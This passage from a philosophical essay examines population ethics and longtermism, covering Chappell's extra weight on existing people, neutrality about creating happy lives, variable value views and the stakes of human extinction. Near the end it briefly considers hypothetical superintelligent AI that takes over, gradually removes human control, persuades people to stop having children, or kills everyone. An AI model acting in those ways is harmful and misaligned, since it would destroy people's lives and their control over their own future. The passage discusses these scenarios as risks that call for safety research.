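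Wilkinson gives a case that points the other way. A doctor can give Jack, a 60-year-old patient, one more year of life. For the same cost, a screening programme would lead to the birth of someone who would live to 80 instead of someone else who would live to 60. Wilkinson suspects that many people would treat Jack, even though the screening programme offers twenty times as many years. That preference suggests a C below 0.05.

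The preference for Jack weakens if we replace him with someone not yet conceived who will exist either way. Chappell's principle gives both people the same extra weight. Wilkinson concludes that the extra weight comes from special duties, such as a doctor's duty to a patient, and that policymakers usually have no such duties to people not yet conceived. Wilkinson discusses choices about who will exist, not how many, so applying this conclusion to extinction would take a further argument. If that argument worked, the far future would count for more than it does on Chappell's view.

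McMahan suggests a reason to give extra weight even to future strangers. If we let a future person die at 60 who could have lived to 80, that person can think bitterly that our choice deprived them of twenty years. If we instead fail to create a longer-lived person, nobody ever has that thought. This helps explain why C might be below 1, but not how far below.

### Before and after the choice

In *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality*, Chappell gave extra weight to people who actually exist or will exist, so the strength of your reason to create a happy child depended on whether you went on to create it. Roberts objected that a reason's strength cannot depend on whether we act on it. The 2017 paper avoids this objection by giving extra weight to people who will exist whatever we choose, since our choice doesn't affect who belongs to that group.

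The weight on a person's welfare still changes once they exist. Suppose C is 0.5, and you can either give Ann 6 units of welfare or create Ben with 10. Before you choose, Ben's welfare counts for 5, so you should help Ann. If you create Ben anyway, his 10 units then count in full, and you can look back without regret. You could also have looked back without regret if you had helped Ann. Chappell accepts that we may be as thankful for a child's creation as for a child's rescue, but holds that we should decide from the perspective we have before the choice. This is consistent, but it means you can approve in hindsight of a choice that was wrong.

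The weights also depend on which options are available. Wilkinson adapts Parfit's example of a couple choosing which embryos to implant. The four possible children are Amy, Bea, Cal and Dee, and each year of life is worth one unit.

| Option | Children and years of life | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amy 70, Bea 40 | 110 |
| 2 | Bea 80, Cal 10 | 90 |
| 3 | Cal 50, Dee 20 | 70 |

Let C be 0.5. If only options 1 and 2 are available, Bea will exist either way, so the 40 years she gains from option 2 count in full. Replacing Amy's 70 years with Cal's 10 loses 60 years, which count as 30, so option 2 is better. By the same arithmetic, option 3 is better than option 2. But options 1 and 3 have no children in common, so every year counts half and option 1 is better than option 3, 55 to 35, which makes the pairwise rankings circular.

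When all three options are available, no single child exists in all of them, and Chappell's principle selects option 1. So on this principle the couple should choose option 2 if the only alternative is option 1, but option 1 if option 3 is also available. Parfit thought it extremely hard to believe that the value of an outcome could depend on what we compare it with. Wilkinson finds it more plausible that our reasons to act could depend on the alternatives. Chappell can use this defence because his principle is about how to weigh people's interests when we decide, but then C cannot measure how good outcomes are in themselves.

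### Replacing a life and continuing it

Some readers do not share the intuition behind the hybrid view. One commenter on the 2022 post saw no moral difference between 100 people living for 100 years and 100 people dying after 50 years and being replaced by 100 others for the next 50, with the same welfare in every year. Chappell asked the commenter to imagine deciding in year 49 whether to save everyone or let them die and be replaced. The commenter answered that we prefer to save them only because we cannot help picturing death as bad, even though the example rules this out. Chappell acknowledged that they might have reached a basic clash of intuitions.

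The reader who proposed C also thought it should be close to 1. Suppose a woman wants a child, and you can either create an infant for her in an artificial womb or save her newborn from a painless death. The mother and child end up equally well off in both cases, so the reader saw little difference between them. But this may be because the child is a newborn. On McMahan's account of interests, an infant has few psychological ties to its future and so only a weak interest in surviving. If that is right, saving a newborn may matter little more than creating one, while saving an adult matters much more. Anyone who sees no difference even for adults should set C at 1, which gives future lives the same weight as the total view does.

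## How critics of longtermism use neutrality, and Chappell's replies

Chappell's calculation for a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk works for every value of C that he finds plausible, but not for zero, which neutrality requires. The philosopher Kieran Setiya used neutrality this way against longtermism in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Setiya supposes that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present size, which adds 8 trillion people. Someone who simply maximises expected well-being should then prefer a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk to saving a million people today, because the cut is worth 8 million lives.

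Setiya rejects the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and turns to neutrality instead. Katie Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, identifies the comparison central to this criticism. Most people think that world peace is better than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, which is better than extinction. Many would see a bigger gap between peace and the 99 per cent catastrophe than between that catastrophe and extinction. Longtermists think the second gap is bigger, because humanity could recover from losing 99 per cent of its population, whereas extinction would prevent trillions of births. If the absence of those people is no loss, as neutrality implies, the common judgement seems right.

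### Utopia, world Z and a barren rock

Chappell replied that Setiya presents a false choice between the total view and neutrality, since MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than the total view. He also complained that Setiya mentions the drawbacks of the total view but none of the drawbacks of neutrality. Neutrality implies that a future utopia, judged in advance, is no better than a lifeless rock. It also implies, Chappell argues, that a good enough party for people now alive could outweigh the loss of everyone who would have lived later. He asks readers tempted by the party to imagine Cleopatra making that choice two thousand years ago.

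Like Glover's infertility pill, the party example works best against the narrow person-affecting view. On Broome's version of neutrality, extra lives make outcomes incomparable, so the party followed by extinction would be neither better nor worse than a long and happy future. That is still hard to believe, though less extreme than Chappell suggests.

Broome's version is also greedy, however, and Steele finds that problem in Setiya's own comparison. Suppose extinction would leave everyone now alive with a lifetime welfare of 10, while peace would give them 40 each and add ten times as many later people at 50 each. In a third outcome, the same people exist as in peace, but those now alive have only 10 each and the later people have 60. This outcome is better than peace if we compare populations of equal size by their total welfare, because for each person now alive who loses 30, ten later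 people gain 10 each. But it differs from extinction only by the addition of happy people, so neutrality implies that it is not better than extinction. Since peace is worse than the third outcome, peace cannot be better than extinction either.

Setiya needs neutrality to reduce how much worse extinction is than catastrophe, but this version of neutrality also means we can no longer judge peace to be better than extinction. A defender can restore that judgement by ranking outcomes according to the interests of existing people, but then the party followed by extinction again ranks above the long future.

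Chappell thinks a satisfactory theory should rank utopia above both a barren rock and world Z, which contains a vast number of lives barely worth living. The total view ranks utopia above the barren rock but not above Z, and neutrality supports neither ranking. A critical range view can make utopia and Z incomparable, for anyone who would settle for that result. On such a view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain range, and lives within the range are neutral. The range can include drab lives and still leave excellent lives above it.

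| View | Utopia compared with world Z | Utopia compared with a barren rock |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Z is better | Utopia is better |
| Neutrality | Neither is better | Neither is better |
| Critical range view | Neither is better | Utopia is better |
| Variable value view with a low enough ceiling | Utopia is better | Utopia is better |

One reader objected that when we picture Cleopatra preventing our existence, we imagine losing something, because existing people can hardly think of never existing except as ceasing to exist. But nobody loses anything if we decline to create new people. Chappell answered that he was appealing to our gladness at having come into existence, not to a wish to avoid death. The reader replied that people can be grateful for their own lives without thinking it important to create others like them, just as an introvert can be glad to be one without wanting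 more introverts. This is a fair reply to the Cleopatra example, but it doesn't address the comparison between utopia and a rock, which doesn't depend on anyone's gratitude.

The same reader pointed out that neutrality recommends an empty future only if nobody now alive wants humanity to continue. People plant trees, do research and build institutions partly because they expect others to come after them, and those wishes count under neutrality. But this makes the value of the whole future depend on what one generation wants, and Chappell suggested that a good enough party might lead that generation to stop wanting humanity to continue.

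Another critic argued that these are puzzles only for people who want a formal theory. The Mere Addition Paradox depends on assuming that welfare can always change in small steps and that a single ranking by overall welfare applies in every context. The critic accepted neither assumption and preferred to judge concretely described worlds one at a time. Chappell replied that this amounts to giving up on moral theory, whereas he had claimed only that the puzzles arise for every theory. The critic's position may be reasonable, but it gives Setiya little help, because neutrality is itself a general principle about value, and someone who judges worlds case by case can still prefer a utopia to a barren rock.

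### The same puzzle within one life

Chappell also argues that neutrality cannot be the general solution to trade-offs between quantity and quality, because the same trade-offs arise within a single life. A century of bliss at 100 units of welfare a year contains 10,000 units. A life of drab moments at 0.1 units a year reaches that total after 100,000 years. If we simply add up welfare, a drab life longer than that is better for the person who lives it, which most people find as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

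Nobody would try to avoid this result by being neutral about extra time, because that would mean an early death is harmless and another fifty wonderful years are no better for you than none. We therefore need another explanation of why the century is better, and Chappell suggests that whatever explanation works within a life could also work across a population.

This weakens the case for neutrality as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but people have other reasons to be neutral. One commenter proposed that satisfying the preferences people already have is good, but creating new preferences in order to satisfy them has no value, even within an existing life. On this view, early death is bad because it frustrates what the person wants. The view also explains why it would be wrong to override everything people care about to give them stronger desires that are easier to satisfy.

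Chappell's counterexample is a child who is temporarily so depressed that they care about nothing, but who would have a wonderful life after recovering. The child's death would frustrate no desire they have now, yet it would plainly be bad. The commenter doubted that someone could lose every preference, including unconscious ones, and still be the same person. Chappell thought that continuing memories, personality and moral beliefs would be enough. If Chappell is right, the example is strong, but it concerns someone who already exists. Someone who accepts neutrality can agree that this child's future happiness matters before the child wants it, and still deny that happiness matters in cases where no child exists.

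### If each extra life adds less value

Chappell thinks variable value views are the most promising way to rank utopia above both world Z and a barren rock. On these views, each added good life adds less value the more lives there already are. One simple version multiplies average welfare by K × N ÷ (N + K), where N is the number of people and K is a ceiling. The multiplier is close to N when the population is small, and it approaches K without ever reaching it as the population grows.

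With K at 100 billion, world A (10 billion people at welfare 100) scores about 909 billion. World Z, with 20,480 billion people at about 0.9, scores about 90 billion, and adding any number of lives at that level would not raise its score much. The multiplier needs a ceiling because if it grew without limit, even ever more slowly, a large enough population of drab lives would overtake A.

But a ceiling that limits the value of world Z can also limit the value of a long and happy future. Chappell's one-in-a-million example assumed 10 trillion future people, each adding as much value as the last. Suppose instead that the value of the whole future, before we apply the weight C, cannot exceed that of a fixed number of lives.

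| Most that the future can be worth | C = 0.2 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion lives (the original sum) | 2 million | 5 million | 8 million |
| 100 billion lives | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 billion lives | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |

The project also saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. At C = 0.5, future people contribute more than that if the ceiling is 100 billion, less if it is 10 billion, and the same if it is 16 billion. Without a ceiling, the project was about fifty times better than using the same money to save 100,000 people now with certainty. With a ceiling of 100 billion, present and future people together make the project worth only 58,000 lives, so a donor should save the 100,000 instead.

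Chappell's two hopes are therefore in tension. He wants a view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and also makes preventing extinction a very high priority. This requires a ceiling low enough to keep Z below utopia but high enough to leave the future enormously valuable. In the example with worlds A and Z, any ceiling up to about 1,100 billion lives keeps A ahead, and at that limit the future could still be worth 550,000 lives at C = 0.5. So the two hopes are compatible for these worlds. But the Repugnant Conclusion concerns every possible population of excellent lives, and some ceilings undermine the priority of preventing extinction.

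It is also unclear whose lives count toward the ceiling. Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have already been born. If they all count, then on the formula above with a ceiling of 10 billion, humanity has already achieved about nine-tenths of the value that numbers can add. The importance of preventing extinction would depend partly on how many people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. The formula also behaves much like a simple average in very large populations, so it can imply that adding happy people whose lives are below the average makes the world worse.

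Chappell mentions perfectionism as an alternative. On this view, the best things in life have a value that no quantity of lesser goods can match. Excellent lives can then add value without limit, while no number of drab lives can equal them, so the original sum still holds if future lives are excellent. But quality can fall from excellent to drab in many tiny steps, and at some step a perfectionist has to say that a very small loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. Chappell says that he is far from confident about any of these solutions and that all the options have severe drawbacks.

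### Extinction and death

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, argues more directly that an empty future is not bad. Once humanity is extinct, nobody is left to suffer from the absence of happiness and progress, so being extinct harms no one.

Chappell calls this the "Epicurean fallacy", after the ancient argument that death cannot harm you because you are no longer there to be harmed. The dead are not in a bad condition, since they are in no condition at all, but death can still be very bad compared with the life the person would otherwise have had. Chappell thinks extinction can be bad in the same way, compared with a flourishing future.

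The analogy defeats the claim that nothing can be bad unless someone is around to experience it, but it does not show that extinction is bad for the people it prevents from existing. When someone dies at 30, a longer life would have been better for that particular person, but no such person misses out when a future generation never exists. Chappell concludes only that extinction could be worse than death in this comparative way. To show that it is worse, he still needs the claim that happy lives are worth creating.

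In a 2025 paper on extinction by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process involves suffering or cuts lives short. On this view, nothing bad would have happened if a superintelligence persuaded everyone with good arguments to stop having children and humanity died out peacefully over 120 years. But killing everyone with drones or pathogens would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill so many people.

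Torres accepts an equivalence view with some qualifications, and still wants to prevent extinction because of what it would do to the living. Going extinct might also cause suffering that other disasters don't, since people could no longer console themselves that others will carry on. On a further-loss view, by contrast, the absence of humanity is bad in itself. The loss can be of something other than happiness, and some philosophers point to art, science, moral agency or projects that earlier generations left unfinished. Someone can therefore be neutral about happy lives and still regret an empty future, although that regret would not grow with the number of happy people who might have lived.

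### What neutrality leaves in place

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, calls neutrality a severe challenge to longtermism. MacAskill argues that people distant in time matter just as much as people distant in space. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas nearly all people in the far future are hypothetical because their existence depends on our choices. Plant later told a reader that neutrality weakens the case for longtermism but doesn't remove it.

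Preventing misery is the part of that case that neutrality affects least. The reader gave the example of an authoritarian state that uses powerful AI to control the world permanently. A longtermist who became neutral about happy lives would still want to prevent that, but might move money from risks that threaten only extinction to risks that could lead to lasting misery.

Neutrality also seems to allow reasons to improve lives that will exist anyway, but the version of neutrality matters here. As in Parfit's depletion case, policies change who is born, so the existence of almost everyone in the far future depends on what we do. Plant concludes that we may be powerless to make far-future lives go better. Steele notes that neutrality about adding people does not require this conclusion. One can be neutral about how many people there are and still prefer, among futures with equal numbers, the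 one with more total welfare, even if it consists of different people.

The interests of people now alive also still count. Plant observes that we already have reason to care about MacAskill's main priorities, including pandemics, wars and advanced AI, and doubts that longtermism changes much in practice. Longtermism does little to change the list of priorities, but it does change how much we should give up for each of them.

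Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how large that difference can be by asking when to develop superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97 per cent would be acceptable. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be a third.

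In Bostrom's model, when waiting makes it safer to launch superintelligence, the best delay is usually a few years at most, because people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of them, and a delay would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. On the figures in Chappell's example, that reduction justifies waiting a little over an hour if only people now alive count, but 29 days if future people also count at C = 0.5.

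In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this person-affecting stance is correct, and that it might be one component of a more plausible view. Critics there objected that a count of healthy years leaves out much of what existing people want, including happy lives for their children and a future for humanity. A defender of neutrality who counts only existing people may therefore still have strong reason to protect the future, if those people care about it.

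### Chappell's practical case

In a 2024 book with three other philosophers, Chappell argues for longtermism without saying exactly how much weight the future should get. He argues that because the future is vast, we have very strong reasons to prefer that it go well. What we can do about it is less clear, but research into that question costs little compared with what is at stake. Chappell doubts that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, will take over the world. But he doesn't expect any given nuclear reactor to fail either, and he still thinks society should pay for nuclear safety. He accepts that a society could spend too much on reducing catastrophic risks, but in 2024 he judged that ours was spending a negligible share of global GDP on them, which he thought was clearly too little.

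His co-authors Samuel Arnold and Jason Brennan pressed him on whether a tiny chance of preventing extinction could matter more than saving many people for certain. Chappell thinks it can, if the probability is objective and well founded. But if a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, he takes the size of the promise itself as a reason to think it almost certainly false. He finds the enormous stakes of extinction much more credible.

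Another objection, which David Thorstad has developed at length, is that humanity may not have a vast future to lose. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, humanity would survive about nine more centuries on average after this one. At 10 billion births a century, that is 90 billion people instead of 10 trillion, and a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk would secure future lives worth 45,000 at C = 0.5. If the risk is 50 per cent per century, it would secure 5,000. Chappell grants that the future may be this short. But a one-in-ten chance that the danger will pass and 10 trillion people will follow would by itself add 500,000 to the value of the cut.

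Much of his practical case does not depend on such numbers. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that we may be roughly as likely to die in a global catastrophe as in a car accident. He argues that some spending on prevention is clearly worthwhile unless we can be extremely confident that the probability of catastrophe is negligible, perhaps below one in a million.

Chappell's most recent statement on AI, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (January 2026), is more urgent. He argues that we should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, and that we cannot be confident humanity would long survive it. He adds that people could gradually lose control of their future even without sudden jumps in AI ability. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions, though he still does not claim that a takeover is likely.

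None of these premises depends on the value of creating happy lives. If there is a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 8 million. Someone who believes in neutrality can therefore accept the whole argument.

One commenter rejected it for other reasons, arguing that superintelligence was very unlikely soon, that companies and governments already took AI risk seriously, and that nobody could usefully study the safety of a technology that did not exist. Chappell answered that a breakthrough is disproportionately likely in a decade of extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts think one may be close. AI progress since January has made the commenter's forecast much harder to defend. Chappell said he did not know enough to comment on whether safety research works.
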